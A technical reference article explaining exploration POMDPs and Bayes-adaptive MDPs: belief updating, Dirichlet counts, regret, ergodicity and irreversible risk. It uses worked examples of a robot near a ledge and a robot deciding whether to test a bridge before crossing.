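# Exploration POMDPs: reinforcement learning with unknown dynamics and safety constraints

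## Decision processes, hidden states and the problem of exploration

An exploration POMDP is a mathematical model of an agent that must act in an environment before it knows how that environment works. The agent may be a robot, a computer program or any other system that chooses actions and receives rewards for them. The model is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, and is of most interest when some errors cannot be undone. It builds on two older models: the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees everything relevant to its next choice, and the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which some of that information is hidden.

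### Markov decision processes

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a Markov decision process (MDP) as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agent ends in state s′ if it takes action a in state s. These transition probabilities are also called the dynamics of the environment. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The process has the Markov property because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

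For example, suppose a robot carries loads along a raised platform. It has two states, on the platform and on the ground below. On the platform, it can take the inner lane, which is safe and gives a reward of 1 per step, or the edge lane, which is quicker and gives a reward of 2 per step. On each step in the edge lane, the robot slips off with probability p. It cannot climb back, and it receives no reward on the ground.

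A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The highest value that any policy can reach satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

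The best value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, using the action that maximizes this sum.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that always keeps to the inner lane has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of always taking the edge lane satisfies V = 2 + 0.9(1 − p)V. If p is 5%, V is about 13.8, so the edge lane is better. If p is 20%, V is about 7.1, so the inner lane is better. The two lanes have equal value when p is 1/9.

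The discount factor explains why, in the first of these results, the robot always works the edge lane even though it will eventually fall. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting by γ is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ, on every step, that the whole run stops. A robot whose run already has a 10% chance of ending at each step has little to lose from a 5% chance of falling.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that faces a similar choice. It earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. One route is direct and needs only 10 steps, but it leads through a crowd, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with the robot's destruction. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely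 be destroyed eventually. Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected value is a poor objective for an agent that has only one life. In this example, however, much of the problem comes from the short horizon. Without discounting, the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the direct route is better again, at roughly 817 points to 800. How far ahead an agent looks therefore affects how safely it acts, even when it knows every probability.

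### Hidden states and beliefs

Suppose fog covers the platform and the robot cannot tell how close it is to the ledge. A POMDP models this by adding a set of observations and an observation function, O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. Because the agent no longer sees the state, it has to act on its history of actions and observations, or on a summary of that history.

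The summary is the belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Acting on the single most probable state would not be enough. A robot that is 80% sure it is in the middle of the platform should still move with care on account of the other 20%, and may do best to stop and take a measurement. After each action and observation the agent revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

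The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief. The factor O then gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there; the other three look alike. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it one cell west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. After the move, the agent does not see the goal.

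| Belief | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After the move, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The middle row comes from the dynamics alone. Cell 2, for instance, receives 0.9 of the one-third probability that was in cell 1. Seeing no goal then rules out cell 3, so the agent divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667. If it moves east once more and again sees no goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.736.

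A correctly computed belief contains everything from the agent's past that would help it to predict or to choose. The agent cannot see the state, but it can always see its own belief, so a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation still applies. The rest of the subject depends on this reformulation, but Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) note in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that it does not save computation, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are only a few states.

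### Acting and learning at once

In the POMDP of Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent is uncertain about its state but knows the transition function T and the observation function O. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without knowing these functions. The robot on the platform may observe its exact position but not know p, so it cannot choose a lane by solving the Bellman equation.

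A step in the edge lane now gives evidence about p as well as a reward of 2. A step in the inner lane gives a reward of 1 and no evidence about p. The problem of exploration is that a robot that starts out cautious and never leaves the inner lane will never find out whether its caution was justified. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the example of an online shop that has to decide which product to show each customer. It can keep to the suggestions that look most profitable so far (exploitation), or try others that may earn less today but improve its later choices (exploration).

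POMDPs already accommodate this double role because they don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. In general, every action does both. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that moves forward and learns that it is in a dead end "because of the resulting crash". Such a crash does little harm in an office corridor, but a robot that discovered a ledge by driving over it would be destroyed.

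Common exploration methods take little account of the difference. Under the ε-greedy method, the agent chooses the action that currently looks best, except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as perhaps the most widely used method in practice, but warns that in many cases it performs almost as badly as possible. Suppose that p is 20%, ε is 10%, and the robot has already learned that the inner lane is better. Half of its random choices put it in the edge lane, so it has a 1% chance of falling on each step. Its chance of still being on the platform after 500 steps is below 1%.

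Another family of methods gives the agent a bonus for trying what it does not know. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes the R-MAX algorithm, in which the bonus for any poorly known transition equals the largest reward available anywhere. A robot that has never gone over a ledge does not know what happens there, so the bonus draws it towards the drop.

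### Chance and ignorance

The "probability of a fall" can mean two different things, and much of what follows depends on the distinction. It can refer to chance in the world, as when a known share of steps on a surface end in a slip. It can also refer to the robot's ignorance, as when the surface is already either sound or rotten and the robot does not know which.

A 20% probability of falling on the first step in the edge lane can reflect pure chance or pure ignorance. If it is chance, with an independent draw on every step, the probability of surviving ten steps is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If it is ignorance about whether the edge is sound and always holds, or is rotten and gives way at once, the probability of surviving ten steps is 80%, the same as for one step. In that case, a robot that survives its first step knows the edge is sound, and inspecting the edge beforehand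 could save it. Under pure chance, the robot would learn nothing from either.

An agent that averages its uncertainty into a single transition probability of 20% loses this distinction. Moldovan and Abbeel keep it in their notation, with an outer average over the possible dynamics, weighted by belief, and an inner average over chance events within each. They also show that using a single averaged model can make an agent take too much risk. In one of their examples, the agent gives equal weight to two possible models. Its policy is unsafe under that belief because it could leave the agent unable to return, but the same policy counts as safe in the single model with averaged probabilities.

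### Mistakes that the agent can undo

Most exploration methods that don't guard against irreversible mistakes assume that such mistakes can't happen. An agent must visit the same states many times to learn the dynamics from experience, and proofs that it will approach the best policy generally need some guarantee that those visits will happen. If the agent can always get back to where it was, it loses only some time and reward when it makes a mistake, so trying everything is a sound plan.

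The assumption takes two common forms. In the first, experience comes in episodes, and after each one the agent is reset to a starting state, whatever it did before. In the online shop, a new customer arrives, and a bad suggestion loses one sale. A simulator is easy to reset, but a physical robot that falls off its platform has to be put back by a person, which only helps if the fall has not broken it.

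The second form is ergodicity. In Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, an MDP is ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy. Baumann and colleagues cite a stricter textbook definition, under which the agent must keep returning to every state whatever fixed policy it follows. They also apply the term to rewards, where it means that the long-run average along one agent's life equals the average across many agents. Moldovan and Abbeel's sense is the relevant one for exploration because it requires only that a way back exists.

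They object that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. They write that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot recover on its own. An agent can also get stuck without being damaged, like a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift and cannot get back up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, observe that "there is no such thing as real danger" in an ergodic environment, so a method built for such environments disregards catastrophic failure by design. A method that wrongly assumes there is always a way back may fail completely, whereas one that assumes the wrong kind of noise often does only slightly worse.

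An agent may still need to take actions it might be unable to reverse. Almost any helicopter flight carries a small chance of a crash, so an agent that accepted no risk would never take off. Formal definitions of safety differ on how much risk is acceptable and over which possible worlds to measure it.

### Regret

Researchers often judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how far its return falls short of a stated comparison policy's. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues define it first for the multi-armed bandit, a problem modelled on a gambler choosing among slot machines. The regret is the difference between the reward the best machine would have given and the reward from the machine the gambler chose, summed over all rounds. A wrong choice in a bandit affects only that round's reward and does not change the machines.

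At the ledge, a wrong choice affects all later rounds, and the robot's regret depends heavily on what its return is compared with. Suppose again that p is 20%, and that the robot tries the edge lane on its first step and falls. Over 1,000 steps without discounting, it earns 2 points, while a robot in the inner lane earns 1,000. Its regret is therefore 998 and grows by 1 with every further step. If it is compared with the best that any policy could do from the ground, its regret after the fall is zero. Some well-known standards of learning use this second comparison. One of them, asymptotic optimality, is examined by Cohen and colleagues and requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible from whatever state it has reached. They conclude that an agent in a trap, which is a state or set of states from which it can never again reach the return it could have had, "is (finally) acting optimally".

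The first comparison also has a drawback, because it judges the agent against someone who knew p from the start. A fairer standard would be the best use of what the agent knew at each moment, taking into account what it could still learn. Applying this standard requires a way to plan under uncertainty about the dynamics. The POMDP provides one by treating the slip probability as something the robot cannot see, like its position in the fog. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the unknown dynamics as a hidden variable with a prior, a belief held before any interaction, and calls the resulting policy an "elegant solution" to the conflict between exploration and exploitation. More recently, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same formulation. Neither description settles what an agent gains and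 loses by treating its ignorance of the dynamics as a hidden state when, as at the ledge, some of the things it might learn would destroy it.

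## Turning unknown dynamics into a hidden state

The exploration POMDP adds the slip probability p, or any other unknown part of the dynamics, to the state as a hidden variable. The agent can then plan over its belief about p, just as a robot in fog plans over its belief about its position.

### The hidden part of the state

Let θ stand for everything the agent does not know about the dynamics. It may be a single number, such as p, or a full table of transition probabilities. Each value of θ determines the transition function T_θ(s′|s, a), the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a if that value is correct. The agent starts with a prior b₀(θ) over these values.

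The exploration POMDP keeps the actions and rewards of the original MDP, but its state is the pair (s, θ). The agent observes s and never θ. On each step s changes according to T_θ, while θ stays as it was:

T((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a) = T_θ(s′|s, a) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise

Because θ never changes, old evidence about it stays valid. A plank that weakens with every crossing would violate this assumption, but the designer could fix the model by adding the number of crossings to s.

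The rule for revising a belief becomes simpler than it was in the fog. The agent sees s, so it only needs a belief about θ. After a move from s to s′, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = T_θ(s′|s, a) b(θ) / P(s′|s, b, a)

A value of θ gains weight if it made the observed move more likely than the other values did. The denominator is the predictive transition probability, which is the chance the agent gives to s′ before it moves:

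P(s′|s, b, a) = ∫ T_θ(s′|s, a) b(θ) dθ

If θ has only a few possible values, the integral is a sum. Suppose p is either 5% or 35% and the robot considers the two equally likely. Its predicted chance of a slip in the edge lane is then 20%. If it takes a step there and stays on, the two values are weighted 0.95 to 0.65, so the belief in the lower value rises from 50% to 59% and the predicted chance of a slip falls to 17%. If it slips, the belief in the higher value rises to 87.5%, but the robot has fallen and cannot use what it has learned.

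### A fully observed process

As in any POMDP, the agent can plan over what it does know, which here is the pair (s, b). The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

where b′ is the belief the agent will hold if it arrives in s′. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation in this form and notes that the update from b to b′ is deterministic. All the randomness is in s′. Once the agent sees the next state, its next belief follows.

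This equation differs from planning in a single averaged model only in using b′ instead of b on the right-hand side. An agent that leaves b unchanged plans as if it would never learn anything. With b′, the agent accounts for what it would believe after each possible outcome and what it would do then. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) calls the pair (s, b) a hyper-state and treats accounting for these future belief changes as necessary for choosing well.

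The original MDP remains unknown, but the agent knows its own belief and the rule for revising it, so it can calculate the dynamics of the larger process. As *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out, the agent could in principle work out its whole policy this way. It could do so before taking its first step. The policy would be a list of conditional instructions, such as "try the edge lane, and go back if the third board creaks", and learning would consist of following the branch that matches what happens.

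### Storing a belief as counts

A belief over all possible transition probabilities is an awkward object to store. The usual solution, when the states and actions are finite in number, is the Dirichlet distribution. This is a family of distributions over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and a list of positive numbers, one for each possible outcome, fixes each member of the family. For each state and action, the agent keeps one number φ(s, a, s′) for each possible next state. Its predictive probability is the share of the total that belongs to s′:

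P(s′|s, φ, a) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σₛ″ φ(s, a, s″)

When the agent sees a transition from s to s′ under action a, it adds 1 to φ(s, a, s′) and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The numbers therefore behave like counts, and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes them as a memory of past experience.

A step in the edge lane has two outcomes, so the robot needs two counts. If it starts with a uniform prior, under which every slip probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the counts are 1 for a slip and 1 for a safe step. The predicted chance of a slip is 1/2. One safe trial lowers it to 1/3, two lower it to 1/4, and three to 1/5. The integral gives the same answer. After three safe trials the belief is proportional to (1 − p)³, and the average of p under that belief is

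∫ p(1 − p)³ dp / ∫ (1 − p)³ dp = (1/20) / (1/4) = 1/5

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A predicted slip rate of 20% is high for a lane in which nobody has ever slipped. It depends on the prior as much as on the trials, since a uniform prior treats slip probabilities above and below one half as equally likely. With this prior, the robot needs 98 safe trials before its prediction falls to 1%. The robot also cannot tell from the counts which part came from the prior. A robot that starts with counts of 1 and 4 and has never been on the platform holds the same belief as one that started with 1 and 1 and has completed three safe trials, so the two will act alike.

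Before any trial, the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 to three safe steps in a row. A robot that kept its first estimate of 1/2 throughout would calculate 1/8. Keeping counts lets the first robot distinguish the chance that a step is safe from its own ignorance of that chance, so it treats each safe step as evidence that the next will be safe too.

Dirichlet counts assume that the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the others, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note is a common assumption. On a real platform, a robot with separate counts for each metre of the edge would learn nothing about the second metre from the first, even if both rest on the same rotten beam. The general equations allow a belief that links the two, but the simple counting rule then no longer applies. Choosing a prior therefore includes choosing whether experience with one state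 or action counts as evidence about another.

Counts make each belief easy to store, but there are still infinitely many possible beliefs. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) points out that an agent can still find an exact solution from its current position and counts if it plans only a finite number of steps ahead. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nearly all working systems approximate the solution.

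### Why the solution needs no exploration bonus

The larger process has the same rewards as the original MDP, with no bonus for visiting unfamiliar states or reducing uncertainty. The agent therefore explores only when it expects what it learns to increase its later rewards.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points per trip by its usual route. A shortcut would earn 15, but it passes through a door that is either always open or always locked, and a trip that ends at a locked door earns nothing. The robot assigns a 40% probability to the door being open, so its first trip by the shortcut has an expected reward of 6. If the robot has only one trip to make, it should take the usual route. If it has ten, it should try the shortcut first. That trip reveals which route is better, so each of the nine remaining trips is worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 points on average. The expected total is 6 + 9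 × 12 = 114, against 100 for always taking the usual route. With three trips, both plans have an expected total of 30.

The equation already produces exploration, and the amount correctly depends on how long the robot can use what it learns. An extra bonus for visiting the door would count the value of the information twice. A large enough bonus would make the robot check the door even on its last trip, when it has no later trip on which to use the result.

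Bonuses are useful when the agent does not solve the full equation. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe a common shortcut, the mean MDP, in which the agent holds its belief fixed while it plans. Such an agent values every trip through the door at 6 points and never goes. Ma and Lee therefore give their algorithm a reward that favours uncertain actions while the agent knows little and shifts back towards ordinary reward as it learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds a reward for information directly to the definition of the model, and acknowledges that this departs from the usual definition. It also warns that a bonus that does not fade can pull the agent's final policy away from the best one.

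At the ledge, the same equation can rule out exploration. With a uniform prior on p, a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards of 1 in the inner lane and 2 at the edge, staying in the inner lane has a value of 10. If the robot has made k supervised trial steps at the edge without slipping, its probability of surviving t further steps there is (k + 1)/(k + 1 + t), and the value of staying at the edge for good is the sum of 2 × 0.9ᵗ × (k + 1)/(k + 1 + t) over all t ≥ 0. The table compares this with the value under a fixed estimate.

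| Safe trials so far | Predicted chance of a slip | Value of the edge, estimate held fixed | Value of the edge, belief updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

After three safe trials, both calculations favour the inner lane. After five, the robot that holds its estimate fixed stays in the inner lane, while the one that updates its belief moves to the edge. Updating makes the edge more attractive only because a robot that survives the next step will have reason to believe the lane is safer than it previously thought. This differs from the door example, where the robot could return to its usual route after a bad result. Here a bad result is a fall, after which the robot can make no more choices.

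### What "optimal" means

A policy that satisfies the Bellman equation over (s, b) is Bayes-optimal. It maximizes the average

J(π) = ∫ V_θ^π(s₀) b₀(θ) dθ

where V_θ^π(s₀) is the value of policy π from the starting state if θ is the truth. The policy may depend on everything the agent has seen, and no other policy that uses the same observations has a higher average under the prior. The claim is about the prior, and it holds even if the prior is badly wrong.

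A Bayes-optimal agent can stop learning while its beliefs are still wrong. After three safe trials, the robot's Bayes-optimal policy is to take the inner lane, where it learns nothing, so it stays there for good. If the true slip probability is 5%, the edge would have been worth 13.8, but the robot keeps earning a value of 10 and never finds out. It made no error in its calculation, since the edge looked like an unfavourable gamble given what it knew.

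Even with a good prior, a Bayes-optimal agent usually earns less reward than an agent that knows θ, because it has to use some of its actions to learn θ. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) proves the stronger result that the Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are wrong in every world the agent considers possible. For example, suppose the delivery robot can give up 1 point to look at the door before its first trip. A robot that already knew whether the door was open or locked would not look. A robot that does not know should look if it has ten trips to make, because looking brings its expected total to 119 points.

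This result shows the risk in a common way of reasoning under uncertainty, in which the agent lists the possible worlds, finds the best action in each, and chooses among those actions. They often don't include inspections and other precautions.

### Where the formulation comes from

Bayesian planning over unknown dynamics is older than reinforcement learning as a field. Bellman and Kalaba, in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, a RAND Corporation paper dated February 1959, consider decisions whose outcomes follow fixed but unknown probabilities. Their state combines the physical state of the system with an "information pattern", which is the current estimate of the unknown distribution. Their recurrence over both has the same structure as the Bellman equation over (s, b).

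They also saw that a value depending on an entire distribution is almost impossible to compute, so they looked for cases in which a few numbers could stand in for the distribution. In their example, a controller tries to keep a quantity near zero, and at each step there is the same unknown probability that a random push disturbs it. The controller can summarize the past with the quantity's present value, the number of steps with a push, and the number without. With a uniform prior, no pushes and three quiet steps, their formula gives a probability of 1/5 for the next push, just as the robot's counts do for a slip. They describe Bayes' rule as a reasonable way to revise the estimate, but not the only one. They end by noting that a real controller may also be uncertain about how long the process will last and even about the objective.

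Later the same year, Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *On adaptive control processes*, wrote that the theory and construction of adaptive controllers were still in their infancy, although interest was high in both the United States and the Soviet Union. In Moscow, Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, compared the problems of automatic control with those of communication theory. Control is "dual" in that the control signal steers the system and probes it at the same time. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning to this literature on dual control. The slightly earlier RAND paper already contains the recurrence and the counts.

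Researchers still go back to a 1967 work by Martin for the general treatment of MDPs with unknown dynamics. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites it alongside Michael Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*. The dissertation's subtitle includes the term "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes", which is now the usual name. Earlier, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Andrew Barto had called the problem intractable in general and proposed approximating it by a collection of simpler bandit problems.

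"Exploration POMDP" is a descriptive name for the same problem and has no particular author. It emphasizes the hidden θ, while "Bayes-adaptive MDP" refers to the fully observed process obtained by replacing θ with a belief about it. Some authors prefer "belief-augmented MDP", as in *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009).

### Models that are easily confused with it

In the exploration POMDP, the agent sees the state s. The phrase "exploration in POMDPs" usually refers to a harder problem, in which the agent must learn how an environment works without seeing its state. Dimitrakakis, in *Exploration in POMDPs*, and Cai, Liao and Carin, in *Learning to Explore and Exploit in POMDPs*, study this problem. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP of Ross and colleagues extends the Bayesian model to this setting. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*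 (2025) describes it as having two sets of Dirichlet counts, one for transitions and one for observations.

Fog also makes the counting harder. A robot that sees its position always knows which count to raise, but in fog it is unsure where it started and where it arrived, so it doesn't know which transition it has just experienced. It needs a belief over combinations of positions and counts, and the number of combinations that fit its observations grows with every step.

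Several other models hide a parameter from the agent. They differ mainly in how often the environment sets the parameter and in the criterion for judging a policy.

| Model | What the agent cannot see | When the hidden part is set | Usual standard for a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive MDP | The dynamics, θ | Once, before the first step | Average return under the prior |
| Bayes-adaptive POMDP | The dynamics, the observation function and the current state | Once, except for the state | Average return under the prior |
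| Hidden-parameter MDP | A few numbers that vary across related tasks | At the start of each task | Average return across tasks |
| Latent MDP | Which of a finite set of MDPs it is in | At the start of each episode | Average return over the set |
| Multi-environment MDP | Which of a finite set of MDPs it is in | Once, often with no prior | A guarantee in every MDP of the set |
| Epistemic POMDP | Which MDP, among those that fit the training data, is the true one | Before testing; the model draws one per episode | Average return under the posterior |

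A hidden-parameter MDP might describe a robot that carries a different load each day, where the load's weight affects how the robot moves. A multi-environment MDP suits a designer who can list the possible worlds but does not want to assign them probabilities. This difference matters for safety because a policy can perform well on average and still fail badly in one of the worlds.

Meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, has a similar structure. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a distribution over tasks. This distribution serves as the prior, and the agent learns it from practice, so nobody has to write it as a formula.

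### Uncertainty left over from training

Ghosh and colleagues apply the construction to an agent that has finished training, and call the result the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means due to a lack of knowledge). The agent has trained in a limited set of situations, such as 200 levels of a video game, and must now act in new ones. Many MDPs are consistent with what it saw. Conditioning the prior on the training data D gives a posterior over these MDPs, and each episode starts by drawing one MDP from this posterior. The agent sees its state but not which MDP it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

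An environment can therefore be fully visible and still behave like a POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map, which shows exactly where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. The robot learned to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trained, so ordinary training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and looking through the windows is better unless it can read more than 95% of new maps.

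They tested the idea on a task in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture and may keep guessing until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. A deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm, chose one label for each picture and, when that label was wrong, repeated it on every later attempt. Agents that switched to random guesses, or worked down their list of labels, did as well as the Q-network in training and better on new pictures.

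An example with two labels shows why. The agent believes that one label is correct with probability 80% and the other with probability 20%. If it always guesses the likelier label, it has a 20% chance of being wrong forever. If it tries the likelier label first and then the other, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent with no memory does best to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. Here those probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

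For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalized each for departing from a combined policy. They compared the combined policy with PPO, another standard algorithm, on four games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test results. The combined policy scored higher on new levels in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. After training on only 50 levels of a maze game, the PPO agent did worse on new mazes than it had before training, but the combined policy did not.

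These results support hedging between models that fit the data, although four policies are a crude substitute for a posterior. The method of combining them is also better suited to games than to tasks where a wrong action is dangerous, such as moving near a ledge. If one policy strongly favours an action, the combined policy still chooses it fairly often, even when the other three avoid it.

Ghosh and colleagues use the same mathematics as the Bayes-adaptive MDP, but their agent gets a single test episode, so information is worth gathering only if it helps before that episode ends. They therefore prefer policies that exploit more than those produced by methods designed for long-run learning.

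### One life or many episodes

The exploration POMDP doesn't specify whether the agent runs continuously or is sometimes reset to a starting state. If it is reset and θ stays the same, its belief about θ carries over from one episode to the next. Ma and Lee use the same algorithm with and without a reset after a fixed number of steps. Whether the agent is reset can change whether a dangerous experiment is worth making.

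Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the edge of the platform is either sound or rotten, and the robot believes it is rotten with 60% probability. The robot has 1,000 steps and does not discount. In a single life, staying in the inner lane earns 1,000 points. Moving to the edge at once earns 2,000 if the edge is sound and 2 if it is rotten, or about 801 on average. The robot should therefore stay in the inner lane until its last step, when a fall would no longer forfeit any later points.

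The same 1,000 steps could instead be divided into ten episodes of 100, with someone putting the robot back on the platform after each. If the robot tries the edge at once and falls, it earns nothing more in that episode, returns to the inner lane for the other nine and finishes with 902 points. Trying the edge at once now earns about 1,341 points on average. The robot can do better by working in the inner lane for 99 steps and stepping onto the edge on the hundredth, which earns an average of 1,361 points if it keeps to the inner lane after a fall. A fall on the hundredth step loses no further reward because the reset comes next.

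If each episode instead has a new edge with its own 60% chance of being rotten, the robot learns nothing about the next platform from a fall. Starting an episode at the edge then earns about 81 points on average, compared with 100 in the inner lane. The robot should step onto the edge only on the last step of an episode, when a fall loses no points and the episode earns 101.

Stepping off just before the reset is the correct plan under the model, but it would be a bad plan for a real robot that breaks when it falls. A designer who trains a robot in episodes and then deploys it without resets also has to change the model, so that either the rewards or the dynamics include the damage from a fall. Otherwise, planning over beliefs can't account for that damage.

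## How planning over beliefs weighs a test against a risk

When the rewards include the damage a dangerous action can cause, the Bellman equation over beliefs determines how much checking is worthwhile before taking it. The following example is small enough to solve by hand.

A robot stands in front of a bridge that is either sound or rotten. It believes the bridge is rotten with probability 20%. Crossing ends the task, and earns 10 points if the bridge is sound but loses 100 if it is rotten. Before deciding, the robot can test the bridge as often as it likes. Each test subtracts 1 point and gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently of earlier tests. The robot can also wait or give up, which leaves its score and its belief unchanged. There is no discounting.

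Crossing at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points on average, and refusing is worth 0. If these were the only choices, the robot should refuse, even though the bridge is probably sound.

### The belief after each result

The hidden variable θ is the condition of the bridge. A "sound" result is nine times as likely from a sound bridge as from a rotten one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the bridge is sound by 9. A "rotten" result divides them by 9. Opposite results cancel, so the belief depends only on the lead d, the number of "sound" results minus the number of "rotten" ones. The odds start at 4 to 1 and become 4 × 9ᵈ to 1.

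| Lead of "sound" results | Probability that the bridge is rotten | Value of crossing now | Value of the best plan | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95.3% | −94.8 | 0 | Give up |
| −1 | 69.2% | −66.2 | 0.81 | Test |
| 0 | 20.0% | −12.0 | 5.22 | Test |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.03 | 8.12 | Test |
| 2 | 0.3% | 9.66 | 9.66 | Cross |

The best plan is to test until one result has come up two more times than the other. The robot then crosses if that result is "sound" and gives up if it is "rotten". The plan is worth about 5.22 points.

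### Solving the recursion

Let C(d) be the value of crossing at lead d, and q(d) the probability that the next test gives "sound". The Bellman equation is

V(d) = max { 0, C(d), −1 + q(d) V(d + 1) + (1 − q(d)) V(d − 1) }

The three terms stand for giving up, crossing and testing. Testing could in principle go on for ever, so it helps to find the leads at which another test cannot be worthwhile. At a lead of 2, crossing is worth 9.66 points. Any plan that starts with another test is worth at most 9, because the test subtracts 1 point and the task never yields more than 10. Crossing is also better than testing at larger leads. At a lead of −2, the probability that the bridge is sound is only 4.7%, so even perfect information would add just 0.47 points on average, less than the 1 point a test subtracts.

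That leaves three leads at which the robot might test, with q(−1) = 0.346, q(0) = 0.74 and q(1) = 0.878. If it tests at all of them,

V(1) = −1 + 0.878 × 9.66 + 0.122 V(0) = 7.49 + 0.122 V(0)

V(−1) = −1 + 0.346 V(0)

V(0) = −1 + 0.74 V(1) + 0.26 V(−1) = 4.28 + 0.18 V(0)

so V(0) = 4.28/0.82 = 5.22. This gives 8.12 for V(1), which is better than the 7.03 from crossing, and 0.81 for V(−1), which is better than giving up. Testing is therefore the right choice at all three leads.

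It is possible to check the result without the recursion by taking the tests in pairs. Two tests agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, in which case the robot stops. Otherwise they cancel and it starts again with its original belief. It therefore makes 2/0.82 = 2.44 tests on average. If the bridge is rotten, the robot crosses only when both tests of the deciding pair are wrong, which has probability 0.01/0.82, or 1.22%. If the bridge is sound, it crosses with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.78%. The value is then

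0.8 × 0.9878 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.0122 × 100 − 2.44 = 7.90 − 0.24 − 2.44 = 5.22

Averaged over the prior, the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 1.22%, or 0.24%. A designer who wants a limit that holds in each possible world would use the 1.22% instead. Both the average and the policy depend on the 20% prior being reasonable.

### The price of information

Suppose the robot may test only once. The result is "sound" with probability 0.74, and crossing is then worth 7.03 points on average. If the result is "rotten", the robot gives up. The test is therefore worth 0.74 × 7.03 = 5.2 points, and the robot should use it if testing deducts no more than that. A perfect test would be worth 8 points, because the robot would collect 10 points from every sound bridge and never cross a rotten one.

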